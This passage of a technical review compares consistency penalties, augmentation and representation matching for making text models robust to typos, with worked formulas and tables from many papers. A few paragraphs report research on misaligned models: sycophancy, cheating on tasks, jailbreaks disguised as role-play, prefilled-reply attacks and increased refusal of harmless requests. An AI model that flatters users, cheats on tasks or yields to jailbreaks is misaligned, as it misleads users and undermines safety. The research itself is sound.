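A linear model shows more precisely how the two methods are related. Suppose the model predicts a number y as wᵀx, where x is the input vector and w is the weight vector. The loss is the squared error. The noisy copy is x′ = x + e, where the noise e has mean zero for every input and answer. Its covariance matrix S describes how strongly it varies in each direction.

The expected error on the noisy copy is the clean error plus a term for the noise:

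E[(y − wᵀx′)²] = (y − wᵀx)² + wᵀSw

The cross term −2(y − wᵀx)·wᵀe averages to zero because e does. Augmentation adds this expression to the clean error with weight α. The total is

(1 + α)·(y − wᵀx)² + α·wᵀSw

Dividing by 1 + α doesn't change which w is best, and it gives

(y − wᵀx)² + [α/(1 + α)]·wᵀSw

Stability training penalizes the squared difference between wᵀx and wᵀx′, which is (wᵀe)² and averages to wᵀSw. Its loss is

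(y − wᵀx)² + λ·wᵀSw

Both methods therefore add the same penalty, but its strength under augmentation stays below 1 however large α gets. With α = 1 the strength is 0.5, and with α = 9 it is 0.9. Combined training has a strength of (α + λ)/(1 + α), which grows without limit as λ increases. If α and λ are both 1, as in *NAT*, the penalty is twice as strong under stability training as under augmentation.

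The limit can be a useful safeguard. Suppose x is a single number with variance 1, y equals x, and the noise also has variance 1. The best weight is 1/(1 + strength). With α = 9, augmentation gives a weight of 0.53. Stability training with λ = 9 gives 0.10, so the model barely responds to its input.

Augmentation can get around the limit by using stronger noise, since doubling S doubles the penalty. But in text, a higher noise rate eventually makes words unreadable and labels wrong, while raising λ strengthens the penalty without adding typos.

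Real typos break the equality because nothing ensures that the changes different misspellings of a word make to the input vectors average out to zero. If the average change is m, augmentation keeps the extra term −2α(y − wᵀx)·wᵀm. When the clean prediction is too low, this term lowers the loss if typos raise the output on average. The penalty discourages any response to the typo, whether or not it helps the fit. The extra term disappears when the clean prediction is exactly right, which matches the three-class example, where the two methods differed little as long as the clean answer was good.

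The linear model also approximates how any smooth model responds to tiny perturbations, because a smooth model is almost linear over a very small distance. Its output changes by roughly its derivative times the perturbation, so penalizing the squared change amounts to penalizing the size of the derivative. *Learning Robust Representations of Text* (Li, Cohn and Baldwin, 2016) starts from this argument. Words are discrete, though, so an input cannot change by a tiny amount. The paper therefore penalizes a related quantity, the derivative of the task loss with respect to a hidden layer, which requires no noisy copies of the text.

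The method was tested on sentence classification, mostly of reviews, with some words replaced by a placeholder. On customer reviews with 20% of the words replaced, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 82.0%. The placeholder stands in for unknown words in general, so the result is only indirect evidence about typos. A typo also changes the word's vector by more than a tiny amount, so a small derivative at the clean text doesn't guarantee a similar output for the misspelled text.

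### When the penalty needs fewer examples

Because the penalty's strength has no upper limit, it can make a model ignore some features completely. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, show that this can reduce the number of labelled examples needed. They analyse linear regression with d features and N labelled examples, whose labels contain random errors with variance σ². The altered copies vary the inputs in d_aug independent directions, none of which affects the correct answer. The penalty is infinitely strong, so the model must give the same output for every copy. Its expected extra error from having limited data is

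(d − d_aug)·σ²/N

For augmentation with equally weighted copies, it is

(d − d_aug + d′)·σ²/N

where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug.

They give a case with 30 features, 50 labelled examples and a variance of 1, in which the copies vary 25 of the features. The extra error is 0.10 with the penalty and between 0.10 and 0.60 with augmentation. Because the extra error is inversely proportional to the number of labelled examples, augmentation could need up to six times as many to match the penalty.

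The size of d′ depends on how the copies change the features. If a copy only reverses a feature's sign and keeps the same label, the original and the copy cancel out, and regression gives the feature no weight, just as it does with the penalty. If the copy only doubles the feature, regression can still use it to fit random errors in the labels. By this reasoning, the penalty should help most when typos weaken a misleading cue without removing it.

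The theorem assumes that the perturbations never affect the correct answer, but Yang and colleagues also analyse the case where they do. As the data grows, the penalty's extra error goes to zero with the best λ, while augmentation remains biased. However, this comparison tunes λ and keeps α, the weight on the noisy copies, fixed. Reducing α as the data grew would also reduce augmentation's bias, so the penalty's advantage comes partly from tuning.

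The experiment compared stability training with augmentation on 10,000 labelled photos in 100 classes. Augmentation reached 69.4% accuracy. Stability training reached 68.6%, 70.6%, 70.5% and 68.7% at λ = 1, 5, 10 and 20, so it did better at only two of the four weights. Its advantage was larger with one altered copy per photo (70.1% against 67.9%) than with 15 (70.3% against 69.3%), as the theory predicts. With ten alterations in a row, which often made the photo hard to recognize, stability training scored 0.7 points lower than augmentation. That test used λ = 10, and a smaller value might have narrowed the gap.

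### Matching the losses instead of the outputs

A penalty on the outputs assumes that both copies have the same correct answer. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, drop this assumption with a method called DAIR, which compares how well the model does on each copy. If y′ is the correct answer for the noisy copy, the loss is

½·CE(x, y) + ½·CE(x′, y′) + λ·(√CE(x, y) − √CE(x′, y′))²

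This is a form of combined training because both copies have labels. In the mild three-class example, the two cross-entropies are 0.105 and 0.511, and the matching term is 0.152. It depends only on the probabilities of the correct answers, not on how the model divides the remaining probability.

The square roots weaken the penalty while the model is still bad at the task. Losses of 4 and 3 give a penalty of 0.07, whereas losses of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1. The plain difference is 1 in both cases. In experiments with rotated digits, Huang and colleagues found that models trained with large weights on several other penalties, including the plain difference, fell to 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten digits. Only DAIR and KL improved on augmentation alone. They helped when the test rotations went beyond those in training, but not when the two sets matched. This may also be true of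 typos, so it is worth testing whether the penalty still helps when the training typos resemble those in the test.

Huang and colleagues also prove that augmentation can fail even with unlimited data. In their example, y equals x plus random error, and a second input equals y during training but is zero at test time. In the altered copies, the second input is a·y plus noise, so it still carries information about y. With a = 0.5 and the variances from their simulation, their formula shows that a model trained with augmentation puts a weight of about 0.48 on x, where the correct weight is 1. DAIR recovers the correct weight as λ grows. An ordinary squared-difference penalty would too, because it also forces the model to ignore the second input.

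An experiment with coloured digits shows a similar effect. Colour predicts the label in training, but the relationship reverses at test time. DAIR and KL both reached about 72% accuracy, close to the 75% limit set by the deliberately wrong labels, while augmentation never did better than chance.

In the most relevant test for text, a model tracks what a user wants during a conversation, such as a hotel in a particular town. The altered training copies scrambled the letters of names, so "cambridge" might become "bmcedrgia", and the correct answer contained the scrambled name too. The scores are the share of turns in which the model got every detail right.

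| Training | Original test (%) | Test with unfamiliar names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No altered copies | 54.8 | 48.4 |
| Augmentation | 59.2 | 53.1 |
| KL penalty | 51.2 | 40.5 |
| DAIR | 60.0 | 56.1 |

Training with the KL penalty did worse than training without altered copies because the penalty pulled together two outputs that were supposed to differ. The same could happen with ordinary typos if a system has to copy names exactly as the user typed them. If the system should correct the spelling instead, both copies have the same answer and the KL penalty is suitable.

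DAIR does not solve the problem of wrong answers on clean text. If the correct class has a probability of 0.20 on the clean text and 0.60 on the noisy copy, the matching term still favours making the answer on the noisy copy worse. DAIR also needs a label for every pair, so it can't use unlabelled text.

### Using text without labels

A consistency penalty needs only a text and a misspelled copy, without the correct answer that augmentation requires. It can therefore use unlabelled text, such as old search queries or customer messages, which for many applications is much easier to collect than labelled examples. The loss then combines the ordinary task loss on the labelled texts with the penalty on the unlabelled pairs.

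An alternative is to train the model on the noisy copy, using its own answer to the clean text as the label. This is a consistency penalty that replaces the clean output with a fully confident one, though it resembles augmentation. It uses the same information as other consistency penalties and can copy the same errors.

Xie and colleagues showed that unlabelled text can make up for a shortage of labels. They trained a model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using only 20 labelled reviews and a large supply of unlabelled ones. Its error rate was 4.20%, lower than that of the previous best model, which had trained on 25,000 labelled reviews. They made the altered copies by translating reviews into French and back, which produces paraphrases rather than typos.

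Their theory suggests that typos would save fewer labels than paraphrasing. It treats each text as a point and connects two texts if an alteration can turn one into the other. A label can spread along these connections, so the number of labels needed grows with the number of separate groups of connected texts. The theory assumes that alterations are reversible, preserve the correct answer and produce texts that could occur in the unlabelled data. Paraphrasing can connect reviews that different people wrote, but a few typos mostly connect a review to misspelled versions of itself, which leaves a huge number of small groups. A typo penalty on unlabelled text can therefore extend the model's predictions for clean text to its misspelled versions, but it probably won't help the model learn much about the task.

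Long answers add another difficulty, because the token-by-token penalty needs a partial answer to start from. *Improving Zero and Few-Shot Abstractive Summarization with Intermediate Fine-tuning and Data Augmentation* (2020) took these partial answers from summaries generated by a model trained on a few examples, and found that the results depended heavily on the quality of those summaries.

### How the penalty fails

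Three failures are worth checking for during training. K is the number of classes.

| Failure | Signs |
|---|---|
| Near-constant outputs | Agreement near 100%, accuracy near chance, clean cross-entropy near log K |
| Copied errors | More pairs with the same wrong answer, while noisy accuracy stalls or falls |
| Excessive penalty weight | Smaller robustness drop, mainly because clean accuracy has fallen |

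A model that gives the same output for every text has zero penalty. In theory, the labels prevent this, because even with an infinite weight, the best solution is the most accurate of the consistent models. In practice, training can get stuck, as it did with the rotated digits. A very large weight also isn't necessary for consistency. A model that gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K has zero penalty and a clean cross-entropy of log K. The best solution for stability training can't have a higher total loss than this, so its average penalty is at most log K divided by λ. With three classes and λ = 10, that is 0.11. Huang and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for DAIR.

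The main risk with unlabelled text is copied errors, because no label corrects the clean output. Xie and colleagues apply the penalty only when the model's highest probability on the clean text exceeds a threshold. Their threshold of 0.8 for small photos would exclude the wrong output in the earlier example, (0.20, 0.75, 0.05), and keep the correct one, (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). A confidently wrong output would still pass. They also sharpen the clean output, which strengthens any error that passes. Their sharpening setting of 0.4 would raise the wrong class in the example from 0.75 to 0.96 if the threshold had not excluded it.

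The penalty does not correct an error that the model makes equally on both copies. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found a related pattern in language models they deliberately trained to misbehave. They tried seven kinds of consistency training, mostly using the model's own answers rather than altered prompts. These generally reduced cheating on tasks but made models more likely to agree with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced this tendency to agree. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to remove behaviour that changes easily and reinforce stable behaviour. However, their tests suggest that much of the improvement came simply from training on the models' own answers.

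A weight that is too large is easier to detect, provided the comparison includes clean accuracy. In a test of DAIR on questions about pictures, raising the weight λ increased the consistency score to as much as 98% but lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points.

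## Penalizing differences between internal representations

A representation penalty compares the vectors inside the model instead of its final probabilities. The obvious version penalizes the squared difference between a layer's vectors for the clean text and its vectors for the misspelled copy. This requires pairing the vectors by position, which doesn't work when a typo changes the number of tokens, as it often does.

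### Why the vectors don't line up

Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek (2022), in *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost*, show how BERT's kind of tokenizer splits the word "misspelling". The correct spelling gives three tokens, and swapping two letters gives four. If the other words in "one misspelling matters" are single tokens, the positions are:

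| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | one | miss | pel | ling | matters | |
| Noisy | one | mi | sp | sell | ing | matters |

Subtracting the vectors position by position would pull the vector for "ing" towards the vector for "matters", and the last noisy token would have no clean token to be compared with. Such mismatches are common in noisy text. Tang, Xia and colleagues found in *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) that BERT's inputs grew by 29% to 30% at a typo rate of 40%.

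Cutting the clean and misspelled texts to the same number of tokens makes it possible to subtract their internal vectors, but doesn't align their words. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, cut texts to 128 tokens to compare GPT-2's internal vectors, and warn that the results for typos partly reflect misaligned words. They left typos out of an experiment that needed matching positions.

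There are four main ways around the problem. In the formulas below, hᵢ is the vector at position i of the clean text, and h′ⱼ is the vector at position j of the noisy copy.

| What the penalty compares | Formula |
|---|---|
| One vector per sentence | ‖pool(h₁, …, hₙ) − pool(h′₁, …, h′ₘ)‖² |
| One vector per word | average over words w of ‖v_w − v′_w‖² |
| Shared positions only | average over matched positions (i, j) of ‖hᵢ − h′ⱼ‖² |
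| Parts paired by a learned matching | minimum over T of Σ Tᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)) |

Pooling combines any number of vectors into one, for example by averaging them. The word vector v_w pools the vectors of a single word's tokens. In the last row, Tᵢⱼ is the weight the matching gives the pair (i, j). The weights for each part must add up to a fixed total, so that no part is ignored. Finding these weights is an optimal transport problem, which *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) uses to match segments of generated answers. Cheng and colleagues avoid matching by training a second network to tell clean from noisy representations, and training their translation model to make the two indistinguishable.

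Tang and colleagues also tested PIXEL, a model that avoids tokens by reading text as an image cut into patches. Typos changed its input length by only about 1%. At the 40% typo rate, PIXEL lost 3.5% of its clean accuracy on film reviews, while BERT lost 20.4%. However, PIXEL was less accurate on clean English and harder to train, and some runs never did better than chance.

### One vector per sentence

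LASER is a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a single vector. It gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, even across languages. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, trained an English version called RoLASER to cope with the spelling of social media posts. The training works as follows:

1. Take 2 million ordinary English sentences and apply a random mix of 12 kinds of alteration, including keyboard typos, common misspellings, abbreviations, slang and missing spaces. About 28% of the sentences stay unchanged.
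2. Encode the original sentence x with LASER, the teacher, whose parameters stay fixed.
3. Encode the altered copy x′ with the student, a 12-layer network that starts from the language model RoBERTa. To get one vector, take the largest value of each coordinate across all token positions.
4. Update the student to reduce the squared error ‖student(x′) − teacher(x)‖².

To test the encoders, Nishimwe and colleagues used each noisy sentence to search for its clean version among all the clean sentences. The table gives the percentage of failed searches. The artificial tests are harder than the tests on real posts because they added decoys, such as clean sentences with a different name or number. The last column shows the results for a second student, which reads characters instead of tokens.

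| Noisy text | LASER | RoLASER | Character-level student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Reddit posts | 4.06 | 2.34 | 3.80 |
| Artificial, mixed alterations | 13.17 | 1.22 | 15.74 |
| Artificial, keyboard typos | 19.60 | 7.09 | 13.49 |
| Artificial, common misspellings | 7.85 | 2.14 | 15.00 |

RoLASER did better than LASER in every row, but the Twitter result means little because the error rates correspond to only two failures for LASER and one for RoLASER among 1,967 posts. The Reddit result is more reliable, with about 78 failures for LASER and 45 for RoLASER among 1,922 posts. Keyboard typos remained the hardest kind of alteration for RoLASER.

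Accuracy on clean text hardly changed. Nishimwe and colleagues also matched the Reddit posts with their translations in five languages. When they used a translation to find the English sentence, the average error fell from 9.3% to 7.6% for the original posts and from 3.4% to 3.2% for corrected versions. In the other direction, the error on corrected versions rose from 3.4% to 3.6%. RoLASER scored 0.3 to 1.3 points higher on three tasks with tweets and 0.2 points lower on a similarity task with more standard text.

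No baseline was trained on the same noise without the distance loss. LASER never saw the artificial noise, and the character-level student used the same loss as RoLASER. RoLASER also has more than twice as many parameters as LASER and benefited from RoBERTa's pretraining. The gains could therefore come from the noisy data or the stronger network rather than the loss.

RoLASER's training is close to plain augmentation. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's vector, which acts as a label, from both clean and altered sentences. No term in the loss compares the student's vectors for the two versions. RoLASER therefore shows that a teacher can replace human labels, but it does not show that adding such a term works better than augmentation.

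A model can place clean and noisy vectors close together and still perform poorly, as the character-level student shows. On Reddit posts, the average cosine distance between its clean and noisy vectors was 0.05, compared with 0.06 for RoLASER and 0.09 for LASER, but its searches failed far more often than RoLASER's. Nishimwe and colleagues attribute this to its clean vectors being far from the teacher's (a distance of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for RoLASER). The student resembles a classifier that usually gives clean and misspelled text the same label but often chooses the wrong one.

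### One vector per word

Comparing words keeps more detail than comparing sentences, and it still works when the clean and misspelled text have different numbers of tokens. The clearest example is Misspelling Oblivious Embeddings (MOE), which Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*. MOE extends FastText, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context. FastText builds this vector by adding up learned vectors for the word's letter sequences, so it can produce one even for a misspelling that wasn't in its training data.

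FastText learns from which words occur near each other. MOE adds a loss that pulls the vector of a misspelling m towards that of the correct word e:

ℓ(s(m, e)) + Σ ℓ(−s(m, r)), with ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

Here s is the dot product of two word vectors, which is large when they point the same way, and the sum runs over five randomly chosen words r. When s is 2, the first term adds only 0.13 for the correct word, but a random word adds 2.13, so the loss also pushes the misspelling away from unrelated words. A setting α divides the weight between the FastText loss (1 − α) and the misspelling loss (α).

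Edizel and colleagues generated 20 million misspellings using a model of the errors that people corrected in their own Facebook searches. They then used the vectors in a program that labels each word's part of speech. The scores are F1, and α = 0 is ordinary FastText.

| Words misspelled in the tagger's training text | Test text | α = 0 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All words misspelled | 30.47 | 28.52 | 32.57 |
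| 10% | All words misspelled | 65.70 | 68.92 | 61.36 |
| 100% | All words misspelled | 79.71 | 81.17 | 73.36 |
| None | Clean | 94.33 | 94.25 | 90.91 |
| 10% | Clean | 94.14 | 93.92 | 90.53 |

Misspelling 10% of the words in the labelled training text raised the score on misspelled text by 35 points, and adding MOE at α = 0.05 raised it by another 3. Without misspellings in the labelled text, MOE raised the score by at most about 2 points, and only at a setting that lowered the score on clean text by over 3 points. In this experiment, MOE was useful alongside misspelled labelled text but was a poor replacement for it. The 3-point gain slightly overstates the benefit because α = 0.05 was the best of eight settings on this test, though every setting from 0.01 to 0.5 gained at least a point.

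A higher α also made the correct word more likely to appear among a misspelling's nearest neighbours. This trend continued even at values of α that made the tagger worse, so the distance between a misspelling and its correct form is a poor guide for choosing α.

*MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) instead trains a replacement for the tokenizer. The replacement reads characters and predicts where the clean text's tokens would end and what their input vectors would be. Jezabek and Singh trained it with squared error on both predictions, using 64,000 sentences from books. The classifier that receives these vectors needs no retraining.

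They also trained an ordinary BERT classifier on film reviews with the same kinds of misspellings, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons with augmentation. In the test, an attack program misspelled up to ten words in each of 500 reviews to change the classifier's answer.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.0 | 58.6 |
| BERT with augmentation | 88.4 | 55.4 |
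| MockingBERT trained without typos | 86.4 | 53.6 |
| MockingBERT trained with typos | 86.8 | 69.0 |

MockingBERT beat augmentation by 13.6 points under attack, but besides its different loss, it has an extra network that reads characters, while the augmented BERT still received tokens broken up by misspellings. Augmentation may also have been a weak baseline, because it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack, which it did not do in most of the other experiments so far. Jezabek and Singh did not combine the two methods.

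### Only the positions both texts share

If a typo affects one word in ten, the other nine have the same tokens in both texts. Training can penalize differences between the vectors of those tokens and skip the misspelled word. The best-known method of this kind is activation consistency training, which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They designed it for misleading additions to a prompt, such as a user's wrong guess at the answer or a role-play story that disguises a harmful request, rather than for typos.

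The method works on the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its result. The loss is

average over layers l and shared positions t of ‖h(wrapped prompt) − sg(h₀(clean prompt))‖²

where h is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and sg is the stop-gradient. The subscript 0 means that the clean vectors come from the model as it was before this training, so they cannot drift towards the wrapped ones.

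Irpan and colleagues first tried to match all token positions, but this made training diverge. They then matched only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. This works well when the misleading text comes first, but in a prompt with scattered typos it would leave out most of the unchanged words. If each word has a 10% chance of a typo, only about nine words on average follow the last typo, however long the prompt is, while a 100-word prompt has about 90 unchanged words.

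A better rule for typos would match every unchanged word by its place in the original text. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) aligns shared text similarly, using character positions. Most large language models process text from left to right, so matching words before the first typo would contribute nothing, because their vectors are identical in both copies. If the only typo is in the last word, the only useful positions are any closing tokens that follow the prompt.

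On misleading prompts, matching the residual stream worked about as well as training on outputs in some tests and much worse in others. The output method, bias-augmented consistency training, trains the model to give its own clean-prompt answer to the wrapped prompt. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, the share of questions on which the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion rose from 67.8% to 80.1% with residual-stream matching and to 79.5% with output training. The results for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers, were less even. These are for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

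| Training | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 93.8 |
| Residual stream | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| Outputs | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Both | 6.6 | 75.7 |

Output training stopped far more jailbreaks than residual-stream training but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Combining the two gave almost the same result as output training alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the residual-stream loss had too little weight to matter.

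Gautam and colleagues added two variants, one of which uses cosine distance to compare activations inside the model's MLP blocks, which process each position separately. The other uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. On prompts containing a wrong suggestion from the user, both variants reduced biased responses far more than output training did. Attention matching lowered the rate of biased responses to about 2% of the original model's, averaged over five models.

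All three representation methods failed in other settings. When an attacker wrote the first words of the model's reply, the prompt was the same in both versions, so there was no difference to penalize. When a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers, these methods made its displays of frustration worse, while output training nearly eliminated them. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend representation penalties only where each position in the altered prompt has a clean counterpart. Typos meet this condition except at the misspelled word, but neither group tested typos.

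### Pushing unrelated texts apart

Like a penalty on outputs, a penalty that only pulls vectors together is zero if every text gets the same vector. Even when the task loss prevents this, different words can move closer than they should. For example, dropping the "r" from either "form" or "from" gives "fom". Suppose a penalty on squared distance pulls the single vector for "fom" towards the vectors for both words. The penalty is smallest when "fom" is halfway between them, where the two squared distances add up to half the squared distance between "form" and "from". If the vectors of the correct words can also move, training can reduce the penalty further only by bringing those two words closer together.

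A model can also reduce squared distance without becoming more robust. Halving every vector cuts the penalty by 75%, and the next layer can undo the change by doubling its weights. Fixed targets, such as RoLASER's teacher or the original model's clean vectors, prevent this. Cosine distance does too, because it ignores vector length.

Contrastive losses address the first problem by also pushing unrelated texts apart. Chen and colleagues use the common form

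−log [ e^(sim(u, u⁺)/τ) / ( e^(sim(u, u⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(u, u⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here u and u⁺ are the vectors of a clean–noisy pair, the u⁻ are vectors of other words, and sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 within the pair and 0.2 to each of two other words gives a loss of 0.40. If all the vectors are identical, the loss is log 3, or 1.10, whereas the squared distance would be zero.

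Chen and colleagues used this loss to train LOVE, a small network that supplies a single vector for any word the tokenizer would break up. Training included hard negatives, which are words with similar spellings but different meanings, such as "dispelling" for "misspelling". LOVE raised the scores of FastText and BERT on noisy text by about 1.4 to 6.8 points without lowering their scores on clean text.

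Hard negatives can conflict with random typos. If a typo turns "train" into "rain", the loss may pull the two together as a clean–noisy pair and push them apart as different words. Filtering out typos that produce dictionary words, as in a search for hard pairs, would remove most of these conflicts. A contrastive loss can also push apart two texts that mean the same thing if they are in the same batch.

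CoIN applies the same idea to the internal vectors of large language models, and *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) applies it to their outputs, using an unrelated prompt as the negative example.

### What matching vectors does and doesn't guarantee

If the final vectors h and h′ that produce the answer are identical, the outputs are identical too. If the vectors differ, the distance between them doesn't determine whether the answer changes. Suppose a model chooses between two answers by the sign of the vector's first coordinate, and the clean vector is (0.5, 1). A noisy vector of (−0.5, 1) has a squared distance of only 1 from the clean vector but reverses the answer, while a noisy vector of (0.5, 4) has a squared distance of 9 and leaves the answer unchanged.

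The squared difference of logits avoids this problem. If the output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix W, this penalty is ‖W(h − h′)‖², which ignores any difference that doesn't affect the output. The model can therefore still represent the typo internally, which a chatbot needs to do to answer a question about the user's spelling. A strong representation penalty discourages the model from keeping that information, even when the training task doesn't require its removal.

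Matching vectors at an earlier layer guarantees less, unless the penalty covers every position that later layers use. If the penalty skips the misspelled word, later layers can still use that word's vectors and produce a different answer.

The two kinds of penalty can also change a model in different ways, so measuring one does little to predict the other. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on outputs, the distance between its internal vectors rose, and when they trained it on the residual stream, the output loss barely fell.

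Representation penalties require more decisions than output training, including which layers to compare, how to align the tokens and how to scale the loss. Irpan and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001 for the residual stream because even small gradients there could change the model's behaviour a lot. Representation penalties need only prompts, while output training first has to generate answers, but Irpan and colleagues still recommend output training overall because it is simpler to run. For typos, the case for a representation penalty is strongest when the model is used for its vectors, as with a sentence encoder that serves several tasks and has no single output to compare.

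## Results in translation

A 2018 translation experiment provides one of the few direct measurements of what a consistency penalty adds to training on labelled noisy text. The penalty improved the score by 0.64 BLEU, but this was on clean input, and the training noise consisted of replaced words, not typos. Later experiments penalized differences between the model's predictions and found larger gains, but most of the improvement also appeared when the two inputs were identical. Meanwhile, large translation models have become much more tolerant of typos without any special training.

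### Where the penalty can attach

In an encoder–decoder translation model, the encoder turns the source sentence x into a sequence of vectors H(x), one per token. The decoder then generates the translation one token at a time. At each step, it takes H(x) and the translation so far and outputs a distribution over the next token.

A penalty can compare the clean and noisy copies at either stage:

Encoder: D( H(x), H(x′) )

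Decoder: average over steps n of D( p(x, y₁…yₙ₋₁), p(x′, y₁…yₙ₋₁) )

Here p is the next-token distribution, and the shared partial answer is the beginning of the reference translation, y₁…yₙ₋₁. Without it, the comparison would penalize harmless differences. For example, "The train was cancelled today" and "Today the train was cancelled" mean the same thing but have different words at every position.

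The decoder penalty also avoids the alignment problem that typos cause for internal vectors, because the reference translation has the same length for both copies.

However, the penalty misses some of the damage from typos because the decoder reads the reference translation during training. After "the United", it will probably predict "States" however badly the source is misspelled. In use, the decoder reads its own earlier words, so one mistake caused by a typo can lead to others, which the penalty never measures.

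### A discriminator on the encoder

Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, attached a penalty to the encoder and kept the labels on the noisy text, so their method is a form of combined training. Two of its three loss terms are the usual cross-entropies on the clean and noisy sentences. The third comes from a discriminator, a small network that reads the encoder's vectors for one sentence and estimates the probability D that the sentence is clean:

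−log D(H(x)) − log(1 − D(H(x′)))

Training updates the discriminator to lower this loss and the encoder to raise it, by reversing the sign of the gradient that reaches the encoder. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for the clean sentence and 0.2 for the noisy one, the two terms add up to 0.33. If it is guessing and outputs 0.5 for both, each term is 0.69. In the experiment the loss settled at about 0.68, presumably an average of the two terms, so the discriminator was more or less guessing.

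The discriminator imposes a weaker constraint than requiring a small distance between the vectors of the two copies, because it evaluates each sentence separately. The encoder could also satisfy this constraint by giving a noisy sentence the vectors of an unrelated clean sentence. The labels on the noisy text discourage this, since those vectors would produce the wrong translation.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence one token at a time. They first trained it normally on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs, then continued training with the new loss, replacing a fifth of the words in each noisy copy. All three loss terms had a weight of 1. The scores below are for clean validation text.

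| Loss terms | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text with labels | 41.38 | |
| Clean text with labels, discriminator | 41.91 | 0.53 |
| Noisy text with labels | 42.20 | 0.82 |
| Clean and noisy text with labels | 42.93 | 1.55 |
| Clean and noisy text with labels, discriminator | 43.57 | 2.19 |

The discriminator added 0.64 points on top of augmentation with labelled noisy text. Without that text, it added 0.53 points, about a third of what the labelled text added. The labelled text was therefore the better choice if only one could be used, but the two gains were almost independent.

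I would not lean heavily on the 0.64.

Cheng and colleagues chose the weights on the same validation set and give a single score for each row, without repeated runs, so a difference of this size could be partly luck.

The ablation also leaves out noisy input, so the only comparison there is between the full method and ordinary training. With five words replaced in each sentence, the ordinary model scored 21.03 and the full method 30.42, and the robustness drop shrank from 20.4 points to 13.2. The method helped much less with noise that was absent from training. The drop shrank only from 8.4 to 7.4 when the test swapped five pairs of neighbouring words, and from 12.7 to 11.8 when it deleted five words. Most of the improvement on those two tests therefore came from better translation in general, and the results don't show how much of the rest came from the discriminator.

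A second version of the method added a little Gaussian noise to every word vector instead of replacing words. It scored higher on clean text (44.44), but its score still fell by 19.9 points when five words were replaced, almost as much as the ordinary model's.

Training was unstable in both versions. After the switch to the new loss, the validation score fell by up to about 7 BLEU before recovering, and it kept oscillating afterwards. An automatic stopping rule needs to allow for the initial fall, or it could end the run before the score recovers.

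The larger problem is that none of this noise resembles typos. Cheng and colleagues intended to replace words with similar ones, and their formula makes a word's chance of selection proportional to e raised to its cosine similarity with the original. But cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the most similar word is at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely to be chosen as the least similar. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries, almost every replacement would be an unrelated word. The model can then recover the meaning only from context, whereas a misspelled word still contains most of the correct letters.

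The next papers in this line used the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) dropped the comparison between copies. They replaced words in both the source and the text the decoder reads, choosing replacements that raised the model's loss, and trained on the labelled results. On the same validation set, an ordinary Transformer scored 44.59, their version of the 2018 method 45.78 and the new method 46.95. In *AdvAug*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2020) brought the comparison back, training the model on blends of noisy sentences to match its own predictions on clean ones, which were held fixed. They found this more effective than training on the reference translation, but gave no separate score for it.

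### Penalties on the decoder's predictions

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction Difference Regularization against Perturbation for Neural Machine Translation*, argue against training on labelled noisy copies. When they blanked out or replaced 5% of the words, the probability of the correct target word rose for up to 30% to 40% of target words. Training on noisy input only for the words that the noise had helped lowered the English–Romanian score from 33.40 to 31.59. Training on noisy input only for the words that the noise had hurt raised the score from 33.40 to 34.57, about the same as training on noisy input for all words (34.53). For English–German, this selective training scored 33.73, against 33.20 for training on noisy input for all words. Augmentation therefore seems to train partly on predictions that the noise has already improved.

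One form of stability training penalises the sum of the absolute differences between the model's next-token distributions for clean and noisy text. When words were blanked out in both the source and the reference that the decoder reads, it scored 0.66 to 0.82 BLEU higher than training on labelled noisy copies, depending on the language pair.

However, the two copies differed in more than their words. Training a Transformer usually involves dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, so even the same sentence gives two different outputs if it passes through twice. Guo and colleagues separated the two effects:

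| Training | English–Romanian | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.40 | 32.55 |
| Labelled noisy copies | 34.53 | 33.20 |
| Penalty, only the words differ | 34.40 | 34.02 |
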